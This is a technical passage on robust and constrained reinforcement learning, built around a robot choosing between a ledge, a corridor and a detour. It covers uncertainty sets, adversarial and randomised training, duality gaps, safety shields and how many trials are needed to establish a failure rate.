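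The 95% confidence level has to apply to the whole model, however. With 1,000 state-action pairs and a separate 95% interval for each, about 50 intervals will miss the true value. For all 1,000 to hold at once with 95% confidence, the intervals must be roughly twice as wide, if the errors are close to normal.

The choice of distance measure matters as much as the size of the allowed change. Allowing the model to shift 0.1 of probability raises the worst fall rate to 15% on the ledge, 11% in the corridor and 10% on the detour. A KL limit of 0.07 also gives 15% on the ledge, but only 6.6% in the corridor and 0 on the detour. The detour stays at 0 because KL divergence is infinite for any model that allows an event the nominal model rules out. That is sensible if the detour has no drop to fall from, but it is a serious gap if the only evidence is a log with no falls in it. In that case, the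 designer should give falls a small positive probability in the nominal model before applying the KL limit.

Engineering tolerances lead to a different kind of set. If a data sheet gives tyre friction as between 0.5 and 0.7, the designer can run a simulator at several values in that range. Testing only the two ends can miss the worst model, which may lie between them. An expert's range, such as "between two and fifteen falls in a hundred", is quick to obtain but has no stated probability of containing the true value, so it is worth checking against any available records.

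A set that is too small gives a false guarantee. If ice raises the ledge's true fall rate to 30%, the robot earns 7 per trip, which is below the guaranteed 8.5 and less than it would have earned in the corridor. A set that is too large makes the robot too cautious. Once the upper end of the ledge's range of fall rates passes 21.6%, the robot takes the corridor. If the set includes every distribution over the outcomes that could occur, the worst model makes the worst outcome certain, so the robot is again following the worst-outcome criterion and takes the detour.

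### When every step goes wrong at once

Iyengar's update lets the opponent choose the probabilities for each state and action separately. This assumption is called rectangularity because the set of possible models is then a product of smaller sets, just as a rectangle is a product of two intervals. Rectangularity makes planning tractable, but it allows every estimate to be wrong in the worst direction at the same time.

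Suppose a path has 100 steps. The estimated probability of slipping on each step is 0.001, but the true probability could be as high as 0.003. Any slip ends in a fall.

| Steps with the worst probability | Failure rate over the path |
|---|---|
| None | 9.5% |
| 10 | 11.3% |
| All 100 | 26% |

Whether 26% is too pessimistic depends on why the slip probability could be 0.003. If the reason is ice along the whole path, 26% is the right figure to plan for. If the errors in the 100 estimates are independent, the estimates are very unlikely to all be too low, so 26% is too pessimistic. A rectangular set can also combine conditions that cannot occur together, such as a gale from the left at one bend and from the right at the next.

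One way to limit the pessimism is to cap the number of bad steps, those where the probabilities depart from the nominal model, as the "Lightning Does Not Strike Twice" model does. The planner adds the number of bad steps so far to the state, so a cap of ten needs 11 copies of each state. Grand-Clément points out the drawback that the agent must know how many bad steps have occurred. For example, a robot that has just taken a safe step cannot tell whether its chance of slipping was 0.001 or 0.003.

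*Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) reports that rectangular sets are essentially the only ones that allow step-by-step planning for rewards of every form. Without some such structure, even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément presents a proof that uses a map with a reward at a single place. The opponent tries to keep the agent away from that place for as long as possible, and the longest absence is a tour that visits every other place exactly once. Deciding whether a map has such a tour is a classic problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm.

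Rectangularity has two versions, which can call for different behaviour. Suppose a robot must turn left or right at a fork, and a crosswind makes one of the turns fail. In the stricter version, the opponent picks the probabilities separately for each action and can make both turns fail, so the robot's worst-case success rate is 0. In the milder version, called s-rectangularity, the opponent must pick one wind for the whole fork, so the robot can toss a coin and succeed half the time in either wind. A random policy is useful here even though the problem has no constraint.

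Training for the worst model also does not reward an agent for finding out which model is true. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always leads to a reward and the other never does, but the agent does not know which. The best policy without memory picks either action with equal probability and gets the reward on half of its visits on average. An agent with memory can get it on every visit after the first. But if the set of plausible models also includes every model between these two, memory does not help, because in the worst model each action leads to the reward with probability one half.

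### Risk aversion as a worst model

Caution about chance and caution about the model are mathematically close. CVaR over the worst fraction α of episodes equals a worst-model average:

CVaR = the minimum of E′[G] over all distributions P′ with P′(episode) ≤ P(episode) / α for every episode,

where E′ is the average under P′. At α = 10%, the opponent can make any episode up to ten times as likely. Falls from the ledge go from 5% to 50%, and the average return becomes 5, the same CVaR as before. A robot that worries about its worst tenth of trips thus scores each route as a risk-neutral robot would under the worst model in this set.

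The entropic measures have a similar form. The entropic risk measure charges the opponent for distorting the model instead of setting a limit:

ERM(G) = the minimum over P′ of E′[G] + KL(P′, P) / β

EVaR at level α does set a limit, KL(P′, P) ≤ −log α, so a KL limit of 0.07 on the ledge is the same as EVaR at about 93%.

This link has a practical use. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, use the fact that the worst average value under a KL limit ε is

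the maximum over η of −(1/η) log E[e^(−ηV)] − ε/η,

where E is an average under the nominal model. The agent can find the worst case by giving more weight to bad outcomes in ordinary samples, without searching through other models. For the ledge with ε = 0.07, the best η is about 0.12, and the formula gives 8.5.

The equivalence is more complicated when an episode has several steps, because the opponent's limit applies to the whole episode rather than to each step. In the muddy yard example, where the robot gets stuck on 10% of trips, the owner cared about the worst 25% of trips, so the opponent can make any whole trip up to four times as likely. If it raises the chance of getting stuck from 10% to 40%, the chance of reaching the junction falls from 90% to 60%. Reaching the junction is now only two-thirds as likely, so the opponent can make a fall there up to six times as likely without exceeding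 the fourfold limit for the whole trip. The ledge is then worth 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 and the corridor 4.51, which matches the earlier calculation.

A rectangular set would allow a fourfold increase at each step, whatever had happened before, so the chance of two accidents in a row could increase sixteenfold. Using such a set corresponds to applying CVaR again at every step, which wrongly led the robot to the ledge. Grand-Clément adds that such nested measures can give different scores to policies with the same distribution of returns, depending on when the rewards arrive. Under fairly general assumptions, the entropic measure is the only one that avoids this and still permits step-by-step planning. Its two limiting cases are the average and the worst outcome.

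The link also does not make α a good way to express doubts about a model, because α multiplies every fall probability by the same factor, whether the estimate comes from 60 trips or 60,000. The set implied by CVaR therefore does not shrink as evidence accumulates, as an uncertainty set built from data does.

### Adversaries and randomised simulators

Robot simulators with continuous states are too large for the exact update, so researchers developed approximations that change what the agent experiences in training. In domain randomisation, the simulator draws new physical parameters, such as mass and friction, for each episode. EPOpt, which Rajeswaran and colleagues introduced in 2016, also randomises these parameters but trains the agent only on the worst fraction of the episodes.

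Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), a 2017 method by Pinto and colleagues, replaces the imaginary opponent with a second neural network. This adversary applies forces of limited strength to the robot and earns reward when the robot does badly. Training alternates between the two networks. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, identify the balance between them as the main difficulty. The agent has no successes to learn from if the adversary is much too strong, while an adversary that is too weak doesn't expose the agent's weaknesses.

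The three routes show that these methods have different goals. The table assumes that randomisation draws each fall probability uniformly from its plausible range, and that the adversary can raise it to the top of that range.

| Training | What it maximises | Ledge | Corridor | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Average under the nominal model | 9.5 | 7.92 | 5 |
| Domain randomisation | Average over all the models | 9.15 | 7.9 | 5 |
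| Adversary | Average under the worst model | 8.5 | 7.84 | 5 |
| EPOpt, worst tenth | Average over the worst tenth of randomised episodes | 1.5 | 7 | 5 |

Only the EPOpt policy leaves the ledge, because EPOpt guards against unlucky outcomes as well as unfavourable models. Domain randomisation barely changes the scores because an unusually dangerous ledge is only one of many possibilities.

### Results under shifted dynamics

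Kim and Sreenath's method, RAPO, combines an adversary with randomised simulators. A small network predicts the η in the formula above for each state and action, which makes the agent's value estimates more pessimistic. RAPO also samples more often from simulators where the current policy does badly. It weights each simulator in proportion to its original weight times e^(−βh), where h is the estimated value in that simulator. With β = 1 and three equally likely ledges whose fall rates are 2%, 5% and 15%, the most dangerous ledge would supply 61% of the training data.

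The test of RAPO used a simulated quadrotor that had to guide a load hanging from a cable along a set path. During training, the load weighed at most 0.25 kg and the cable was at most 0.5 m long. In the shifted test, the load weighed 0.5 kg, the cable was 1 m long, and random disturbances were up to twice as strong. A crash meant touching the ground, tilting by more than 60° or straying more than a metre from the path.

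| Method | Tracking error, familiar conditions | Tracking error, shifted conditions | Crashes, shifted conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| EPOpt | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| RARL | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

RAPO lost almost no performance in familiar conditions, and every robust method crashed less often than PPO. The exact crash rates deserve little trust, because Kim and Sreenath say that they come from 20 episodes, but 12% and 16% of 20 are not whole numbers. Twenty episodes are also too few to establish a low crash rate, as are TRC's ten on a real robot. The tracking errors leave out episodes that ended in a crash, which makes the methods that crashed most look better than they should.

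Kim and Sreenath trained simulated walking robots with mass, inertia, friction and motor strength between 0.8 and 1.2 times their normal values, then tested them between 0.5 and 1.5 times. Outside the training range, PPO's return collapsed. Domain randomisation delayed the decline, while RAPO's return fell only modestly. Removing either of RAPO's two components made it less robust, and removing both led to the steepest drop.

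A much broader comparison suggests that these gains shrink when conditions change a lot. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 robust and six standard algorithms under 220 kinds of disturbance, with five training runs per algorithm. On a scale where 0 and 100 are fixed reference returns for each task, the robust methods led by an average of 10.3 points under the mildest disturbances but only 5.1 under the most severe. Both groups' scores fell as the disturbances grew. Some of the lead reflects differences between the groups' underlying learning algorithms.

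Chen and colleagues also found that methods did not reliably do best under the type of disturbance they were designed for. Domain randomisation with SAC performed best under changed dynamics, as its design would suggest, but also under delayed actions. When several disturbances occurred together, even the strongest methods scored less than half as much as normal.

An uncertainty set over transition probabilities does not protect against errors in what the robot sees. In a test with a robot that acts on camera images and written instructions, performance fell to 95% of normal under the largest change in gravity and to 33% under the strongest image blur. The designer has to identify what is likely to change before deciding what to randomise.

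Another approach adapts to new conditions instead of finding one policy that tolerates them all. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) trains a network that takes a description of the dynamics and the reward as input, so it can choose suitable actions for combinations it has not seen. On small grid tasks, it reached 93.6% policy accuracy, compared with 86.7% for a method that adapts only to new rewards. Despite the name, it optimises an average over models, not the worst case. It also needs a description of the new dynamics, and the agent has no margin for error if that description is wrong.

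The clearest evidence that a high return can hide failures comes from Chen and colleagues' test with a robot arm opening a drawer. PPO with domain randomisation and SPiDR, a method that also accounts for a safety cost, both achieved 99.6% on task performance. The cost measured how far the arm strained against its joint limits. SPiDR stayed within the cost budget in 84% of episodes, while PPO with domain randomisation never did.

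## Keeping the constraint under the worst plausible model

With a 2% limit on falls, the best policy under the nominal model takes the ledge on a quarter of trips and the corridor on the rest. If the true fall probabilities are at the top of their plausible ranges, that policy falls on 0.25 × 15% + 0.75 × 2% = 5.25% of trips. Training for the worst model does not fix this unless the owner also requires the limit to hold under that model, because a robot that is not penalized for falling still prefers the ledge.

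### The robust constrained problem

A robust constrained Markov decision process applies the worst-model test to the constraints as well as to the return. Given an uncertainty set U, the problem is to

maximise over π the minimum of R(π, P) over all P in U,

subject to: the maximum of Cᵢ(π, P) over all P in U is at most dᵢ, for every i.

| Policy | Falls, nominal | Falls, worst model | Return, nominal | Return, worst model |
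|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge | 5% | 15% | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| Ledge on a quarter of trips, corridor on the rest | 2% | 5.25% | 8.315 | 8.005 |
| Corridor | 1% | 2% | 7.92 | 7.84 |
| Corridor on half of trips, detour on the rest | 0.5% | 1% | 6.46 | 6.42 |

With the 2% limit applied to the worst model, the best policy is to take the corridor every time. The robot could still take the ledge occasionally, but each ledge trip would require replacing 6.5 corridor trips with detours, which loses far more reward than the ledge adds. Compared with the nominal optimum, the stricter requirement lowers average return by 0.395 and the worst-case failure rate from 5.25% to 2%.

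More trials on the ledge would not change this result, because the corridor alone uses up the whole limit in the worst case. The owner would first have to show that the corridor's risk is below 2%.

### When reward and cost have different worst models

In this example, the highest fall probabilities are the worst case for both the return and the failure rate, but the two can have different worst cases. Suppose the corridor's doors may be locked on up to 20% of trips, and a robot that finds them locked goes home with no reward and no chance of falling. The return is lowest when the doors are locked on 20% of trips, at 0.8 × 0.98 × 8 = 6.27, and the robot then falls on 1.6% of trips. Falls are most common, at 2%, when the doors are never locked. Checking the constraint only under the model with the lowest return would therefore underestimate the worst-case failure rate.

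This difference undermines the Lagrangian method. In an ordinary CMDP, where the duality gap is zero, R − λC is the expected return for the combined reward r − λc in one model. In the robust problem, the worst return and the worst cost can come from different models, so their weighted difference may not be the return of any single decision problem.

Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, explain that this also rules out step-by-step planning and linear programming. The main remaining option is to improve the policy by following gradients, and they prove that this can get stuck. For every discount factor γ, there is a problem with only two models in which a gradient method can settle on a suboptimal policy for the given λ. The shortfall is at least 3γ/16 of the largest possible total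 cost, or about 17% at γ = 0.9. At that policy, a change that improves the objective under one model worsens the constraint under the other by the same amount, so the two gradients cancel.

### A duality gap with two states

A method could find the wrong value even if it never got stuck. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove this with a two-state example in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*. We can recast the example as a robot that earns a reward of 1 for each step at its base but must sometimes visit an inspection point. At the base, the robot can stay or try to leave. An attempt to leave fails with probability p, which is known only to lie between 0.25 and 0.75. From the inspection point, the robot always returns to base on the next step.

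Let x be the probability that the robot tries to leave when it is at the base. With γ = 0.5, the discounted numbers of steps at the two places are

base: 4 / (2 + x(1 − p)) and inspection point: 2x(1 − p) / (2 + x(1 − p)).

The first number is the return, and the second is the number of inspections, which the constraint requires to be at least 0.1. The return is lowest when attempts usually succeed (p = 0.25), because the robot is then away more often. That model also gives the most inspections, so the constraint is easiest to meet under it. The number of inspections is lowest when attempts usually fail (p = 0.75).

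At p = 0.75, the robot meets the requirement only if x is at least 0.421. At x = 0.421, its worst-case return is 4 / (2 + 0.75 × 0.421) = 1.727, which is the true optimum. The Lagrangian method instead adds λ times the surplus of inspections to the return and uses λ = 2.45, the value that minimizes the best score.

| Policy | Worst-case return | Worst-case inspections | Score at λ = 2.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
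| Never try to leave | 2 | 0 | 1.755 |
| Try with probability 0.421 at each step | 1.727 | 0.1 | 1.727 |
| Always try to leave | 1.455 | 0.222 | 1.755 |

The dual value is 1.755, so the gap is 0.027. The correct policy scores lower than both extremes, so a training method that optimised the score would never choose it. Strict feasibility guarantees a zero gap in an ordinary CMDP, but not here. This problem is strictly feasible, since a robot that always tries to leave makes more than twice the required number of inspections even in the worst case.

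With a single known p, the discounted return and discounted inspections always add up to 2, because each step at the inspection point is a step away from the base. The two therefore trade off along a straight line, and there is no gap. When the worst case is taken separately for each, the trade-off becomes a curve that dips below the straight line between its endpoints.

The robot can reach the straight line again by randomising once, before each episode. With probability 0.45 it tries to leave at every opportunity in that episode, and otherwise it never tries. Its worst-case number of inspections is 0.45 × 0.222 = 0.1, and its worst-case return is 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × 1.455 = 1.755, which equals the dual value.

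The gap therefore depends on which policies the designer allows. Ma and colleagues note that a 2024 proof of a zero gap relies on letting the agent randomly pick a deterministic policy at the start of each episode. They exclude this kind of randomisation to stay close to the classical definition. It suits a requirement that averages over many episodes, but it wouldn't help an owner who needed inspections in every episode, since 55% of episodes would have none.

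A gap of 0.027 is also under 2% of the optimum, and no other inspection requirement makes it noticeably larger in this example. Ma and colleagues point out that a multiplier method can still reach a good policy when there is a gap. However, the usual proof no longer shows that it will.

### The rectified method

Ma and colleagues avoid multipliers by working on one quantity at a time. Their method, Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), keeps a target for the return and repeats these steps:

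1. Estimate the worst-case return and the worst-case value of each constraint for the current policy.
2. If the policy violates any constraint by more than a tolerance δ, update it to reduce that violation and ignore the reward.
3. If the constraints hold but the return is more than δ below the target, update the policy to raise the return.
4. If everything is within tolerance, save the policy and set the target to its return.

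The published pseudo-code lists no policy update for the fourth case, so an implementation needs an added step that raises the return above the target. RRPO differs mainly in having this target from CRPO, a 2021 method for ordinary CMDPs that alternates between reward and constraints in a similar way. CRPO picks its final policy at random from the acceptable ones it found, whereas RRPO keeps the best. In a test with a simulated running robot, the return of RRPO's final policy varied much less than CRPO's.

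After T updates, RRPO's return provably falls short of the optimum by at most the sum of two terms. The first is of order 1/√T, and the second is proportional to the diameter of the uncertainty set, which is the largest distance between the transition probabilities of any two models in it. The bound on constraint violations has the same form. More training shrinks the first term but not the second. For the ledge alone, the diameter is 0.15 − 0.02 = 0.13. The less the owner knows, the larger the diameter and the weaker the guarantee. The first version of the paper left out the second term because of a mistake in the proof, found during public review.

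Ma and colleagues add that a method trained only on the nominal model should have the same kind of bound. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer RRPO over CRPO, and the evidence for RRPO comes from experiments.

### The epigraph method and its erratum

Kitamura and colleagues also treat the return as something to be met, but search for the right target systematically. In terms of return, their epigraph method works as follows:

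1. Choose a target return y halfway between the lowest and highest possible values.
2. Look for the policy that makes the largest shortfall as small as possible, counting both the shortfall from y and the violation of each constraint, all in the worst case.
3. If the largest shortfall is zero or less, the target is achievable, so raise y. Otherwise lower it.
4. Repeat, halving the range each time.

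For the three routes and a worst-case limit of 2%, the search starts between 0 and 10. Targets of 5 and 7.5 are achievable, 8.75 and 8.125 are not, 7.81 is, and 7.97 is not. After six tries, the range is 7.81 to 7.97, which contains the corridor's 7.84.

Each update in step 2 follows the gradient of the largest current shortfall. It never adds gradients from different models, so they cannot cancel as they do in the Lagrangian method. Kitamura and colleagues originally concluded that the method always finds a nearly optimal policy, using a number of worst-case evaluations that grows as 1/ε⁴ for an error of ε.

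That conclusion is wrong, and an erratum on the paper's first page withdraws it. The proof relied on the assumption that facing the worse of two models is equivalent to facing some average of them. In the erratum's counterexample, one player picks y, then an opponent picks x between −1 and 1 to maximize xy. If y must be −1 or 1, the opponent can always get 1, but if y can be an average of the two, the first player picks 0 and the opponent gets 0. Without this assumption, the search in step 2 can also get stuck.

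No repair can restore the full guarantee unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) proves that finding a nearly optimal policy for a robust constrained problem is NP-hard, even when the set of models is finite and has the rectangular structure that makes ordinary robust planning tractable. Deciding whether any feasible policy exists is also NP-hard.

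The epigraph method's target search is still correct if another method solves step 2, and its experimental results are still valid. Kitamura and colleagues tested it on randomly generated problems with five constraints, averaging over ten seeds. It quickly found feasible policies with low costs in all three settings, while Lagrangian methods failed to find any feasible policy in some of them.

*Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) removes the search for a target. Its method minimises the larger of two numbers: the worst-case objective cost divided by a large constant, and the largest constraint violation. While the policy badly violates a constraint, the violation is the larger number and training reduces it. Once the constraints hold, training reduces the objective cost. On four test problems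 with γ = 0.9, the method took between a quarter and a half of the epigraph method's running time. It also avoids the risk that one noisy estimate sends the target search into the wrong half of the range. But the paper's claim that the method finds a nearly optimal policy in a number of updates that grows only as 1/ε² is hard to reconcile with the 2026 hardness result.

Checking a policy is much easier than finding the best one. With a rectangular uncertainty set, ordinary robust planning can compute the worst-case value of each constraint for a fixed policy. However the policy was trained, the designer should run this check separately for each constraint, using the worst model for that constraint.

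### The slippery grid

Ma and colleagues tested RRPO on a grid of four rows and six columns with two paths from the start to a target. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the target, −1 for landing on a block and −0.1 for any other move. Landing on a block or moving off the grid also has a cost of 1, and the expected discounted cost must stay below 0.2, or roughly one such mistake every five episodes. Moves always go where the agent intends during training, but may slip during the test.

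CRPO learned the shortest path, which is safe only if no slips occur, while RRPO learned the longer path, which stays within the limit even in the worst case. RRPO should behave this way, but the grid was built to separate the two paths, so the result demonstrates the method more than it tests it.

In a second experiment, a car had to climb out of a valley without exceeding a speed of 0.06. Both methods reached the goal under normal gravity. When Ma and colleagues increased gravity by 20%, RRPO's policy broke the speed limit much less.

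### Mirror-descent robustness tests

*Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens and Nitanda, 2025) keeps the multiplier and adds an adversary. Training alternates between three updates: the policy improves its penalised return while staying close to the previous policy, the adversary changes the transition probabilities to lower that return, and the multiplier rises or falls with the measured cost.

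The adversary looks for one model that is bad for the return and the constraint together. This keeps each update simple but can, in theory, make the duality gap larger. In the two-state example, the return and the number of inspections always add up to 2 under any one model, so at λ = 1 every policy scores 2 − 0.1 = 1.9, well above the true optimum of 1.727. Bossens and Nitanda assume strict feasibility and write that it implies a zero gap, but the two-state example is strictly feasible and has a nonzero gap.

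The experiments compare training with and without each component. In the first task, the agent balances a pole on a cart while keeping the cart's average speed low. Bossens and Nitanda tested the trained policies at 11 levels of distortion in 16 directions, with ten seeds. The penalised return subtracts a large penalty for breaking the constraint. These are the results after 200,000 training steps.

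| Training | Average return | Average penalised return | Penalised return in the worst test condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60.9 | −231.1 | −819.0 |
| Adversary only | 62.8 | −425.9 | −2,196.0 |
| Constraint only | 42.5 | 36.1 | −17.8 |
| Both | 39.5 | 37.3 | 12.3 |

Most of the improvement comes from the constraint. Adding the adversary to the constraint made almost no difference on average, but it raised the result in the worst condition from −17.8 to 12.3 and lowered return by 3 points. Without a constraint, the adversary made the violations worse, just as training the robot for the worst model kept it on the ledge.

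The second task, managing an inventory, gave a different result. After 400,000 steps, training with the constraint alone had an average penalised return of −838.1 and a worst result of −939.1. Adding the adversary lowered these to −932.5 and −1,117.7. A variant with smoother multiplier updates brought returns back to the level of the constraint alone, but no higher. It learned faster, reaching −838.1 after 16,000 steps, when the constraint alone was at −941.9. Every method still broke the constraint on average, so this task provides little evidence about how to satisfy one robustly.

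### Shields built from samples

All these methods can violate the constraint while they learn. A shield prevents that, but the probabilistic shields described earlier need exact transition probabilities. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compute the shield for an uncertainty set instead. The owner supplies a temporal-logic formula and the highest acceptable probability of breaking it. The procedure has three parts:

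1. Sample every action many times in every state that matters for safety, and compute a confidence interval for each transition probability.
2. For each state, compute the lowest probability of breaking the formula that the agent can guarantee, whatever the true probabilities are within their intervals.
3. While the agent acts, keep a violation budget, which starts at the acceptable probability. At each step, the agent proposes a probability for each action and a budget for each possible next state. No budget may be lower than the value from part 2, and the expected next budget under the worst probabilities may not exceed the current one.

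A state in which the agent has already broken the formula has a budget of 1, so any risk of reaching it uses up part of the current budget.

In the earlier example, the robot must cross the last of three stretches of ice but can bypass the first two. Each crossing has a 10% risk of a fall, and the limit for the trip is 20%. If the robot crosses the first stretch safely, the risk allowed for the rest of the trip is (0.2 − 0.1)/0.9 = 11.1%. Crossing both remaining stretches has a 19% risk, so the shield lets the robot cross the second only about one time in eight. Now suppose we know from the samples only that the risk of each crossing is at most 12%. Crossing the first and third stretches could then lead to a fall on 1 − 0.88² = 22.6% of trips, which is above the limit. The shield therefore lets the robot cross the first stretch on at most 76% of trips, and doesn't let it cross the second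 if it has crossed the first.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield accepts meets the limit under every model in the set. They also prove that the shield need not exclude any policy that meets the limit under all those models, provided the calculation in part 2 is exact and the model used for safety includes everything the policy depends on. Heck and colleagues had shown that an ordinary shield cannot both guarantee the limit and allow every policy that meets it. This shield can do both because the agent commits in advance to a budget for each state it might reach next.

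If the intervals contain all the true probabilities, the limit also holds in the real environment, from the first training episode onwards. The experiments used intervals that contain them all with 95% confidence. Reaching that confidence takes more samples when there are more probabilities to estimate. To show that the corridor's fall probability is below 2%, the owner would need 183 trips without a fall if that were the only probability in the model, but 525 if it were one of 1,000.

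No number of samples can prove that a transition is impossible, so the designer must know in advance either which transitions are possible or the smallest probability that any possible transition can have. The samples must also include dangerous actions. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues collected theirs in a simulator.

### Safety and return as the samples grow

The experiments covered six small environments, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. In one, an agent on a slippery grid had to reach a medic within ten steps of hitting any bomb and stay there for one more step, and it had to meet this requirement in 99% of runs. In another, the agent played a version of Pac-Man and had to avoid the ghost in 95% of runs. The shield's model left out the coins, which reduced it to 4,624 states.

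| Samples | Robust shield | Shield built from point estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | In some tasks, no policy meets the limit for every model, so there is no shield | Exists, but often breaks the limit |
| Moderate | Failure rate well within the limit, lower return | High return, but often breaks the limit |
| Many | Return close to that of a shield with the true probabilities | Similar |

With little data, the agent therefore earns less reward under the robust shield than under the ordinary one, but the ordinary shield is less safe. The ordinary shield's good returns are misleading because part of the reward comes from risks that the limit forbids. In slippery Pac-Man, small samples left the intervals so wide that the robust shield could not be built. That is inconvenient, but it shows that the owner needs to collect more data before letting the agent act.

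The measured failure rates are less convincing than the proof. Each came from 15 episodes in each of three training runs, too few to tell a 5% failure rate from a 10% one. Four of the six environments also allowed the agent to break the formula in half of its runs, a much looser limit than most owners would accept.

### Disturbed observations

An uncertainty set over transition probabilities does not cover a robot's mistakes about its current state. Suppose the ledge is icy on a fifth of days, and the robot falls there on exactly 15% of trips when the ledge is icy and exactly 2% when it is dry. A sensor reports the ice, so the robot takes the ledge on dry days and the corridor, where it falls on 1% of trips, on icy days.

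| Sensor | Failure rate | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 1% = 1.8% | 9.42 |
| Misses the ice on every icy day | 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 15% = 4.6% | 9.54 |

The faulty sensor more than doubles the failure rate and raises the return, because it sends the robot along the higher-reward route more often. An attacker could make the robot fall more often by hiding the ice, without interfering with the robot's movements.

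To guard against this, the designer specifies how far an observation may be from the truth and requires the constraint to hold for the worst observations within that range. During training, an adversary alters the policy's observations instead of the environment's response. It chooses the observations that lead to the highest cost, and the multiplier is updated using that cost. Suppose the robot's sensor may miss the ice on up to a tenth of icy days. The failure rate is then up to 2.08%, just over the 2% limit, and the robot can return to the limit by taking the corridor on about 7% of the days when the sensor reports a dry ledge. If the sensor could miss the ice every time, the robot would have to take the corridor far more often.

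Choosing the adversary's range takes as much judgement as choosing the size of an uncertainty set. A range based on ordinary sensor noise gives no protection against a camera covered in mud or a person who deliberately feeds the robot false readings.

Shields need the same correction, because a shield that looks up the wrong state can allow unsafe actions. In the earlier table for a robot approaching a drop, a robot at speed 2 with two free cells ahead must brake. If its sensor wrongly reports three free cells, the table also allows it to hold its speed, which takes it to the last cell at speed 2 and makes a fall certain. A safe shield would allow only actions permitted in every state consistent with the reading. If the sensor can be wrong by one cell, a reading of three free cells could mean two, three or four, and braking is the only action permitted in all three cases.

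## Measuring how often the trained policy fails

All the methods described so far rely on assumptions about the environment, the sensors or the training data, and any of these assumptions may be wrong. Somebody therefore has to test the finished policy and decide whether to accept it. The test can also be misleading, usually because it had too few trials or took place in the wrong conditions.

### What to report

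This decision requires more than one failure rate. The table lists what the owner should ask for, using the robot that always takes the corridor as an example.

| Figure | Example | Why it needs its own entry |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in use | 1% of trips under the nominal model, 2% under the worst | The rate depends on the model |
| Failures during training | About 70 falls before the robot first left the ledge | These falls do real damage outside a simulator |
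| Severity | Repair bill for an average fall and for the worst one | Policies with equal failure rates can do very different damage |
| Return | 7.92 under the nominal model, 7.84 under the worst | A robot that never leaves its base never falls either |

The failure rate should be reported with the number of trials. A robot with no falls in 20 trips and one with no falls in 2,000 both have a measured failure rate of zero, but at 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as 14% for the first and 0.15% for the second.

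### Safety Gym's cost rate

Ray and colleagues report the final policy's return and cost, and the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. With episodes of 1,000 steps and a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode, a cost rate of 0.025 or less means that training episodes met the limit on average. Ray and colleagues count all costs, not only those above the limit, because each unsafe step carries some risk even in an episode that stays within the limit.

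The cost rate doesn't show when violations happened. Suppose two training runs each last 1,000 episodes. One has 25 unsafe steps in every episode, while the other has none for 900 episodes and then 250 in each of the last 100. Both have a cost rate of 0.025, but the second run ends with a policy that has ten times as many unsafe steps as the limit allows. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a run with large swings can have the same cost rate as a steady one, and that a long run can average away a bad start. The rate also doesn't measure severity, because Safety Gym's default cost is 1 for any unsafe step. Since the rate describes training, a buyer of a finished policy also needs that policy's failure rate.

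### How many trials are enough

If a policy's true failure rate is p, the probability that it completes n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the owner needs enough failure-free trials to bring this probability down to 5%.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 2% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |

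A good approximation is 3 divided by the rate. The robust shield needed 183 trips for the same 2% because its two-sided confidence interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error in this direction.

These numbers make ordinary testing impractical for very rare failures. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. To show a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about the report. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety, since existing fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive enough miles.

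A test that allows no failures also rejects many good policies. A policy with a true failure rate of 1% passes the 149-trip test only 22% of the time. A longer test can allow some failures and still support the same claim, that the failure rate is below 2%.

| True failure rate | Passes 149 trials with no failures | Passes 1,000 trials with at most 12 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 4% |
| 1% | 22% | 79% |
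| 0.5% | 47% | 99.8% |
| 0.1% | 86% | Over 99.9% |

The first row matters for constrained training because the policy with the highest return usually fails as often as the limit allows. A robot that falls on exactly 2% of trips will nearly always fail a test that requires evidence of a rate below 2%. The owner should therefore train with a stricter limit than the acceptance test uses, although this lowers the return somewhat.

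These calculations assume independent trials. If the ledge is icy on a fifth of days and the owner runs 15 trips on each of ten mornings, there is an 11% chance that none of the mornings is icy, in which case the 150 trips provide no information about how often the policy fails on ice.

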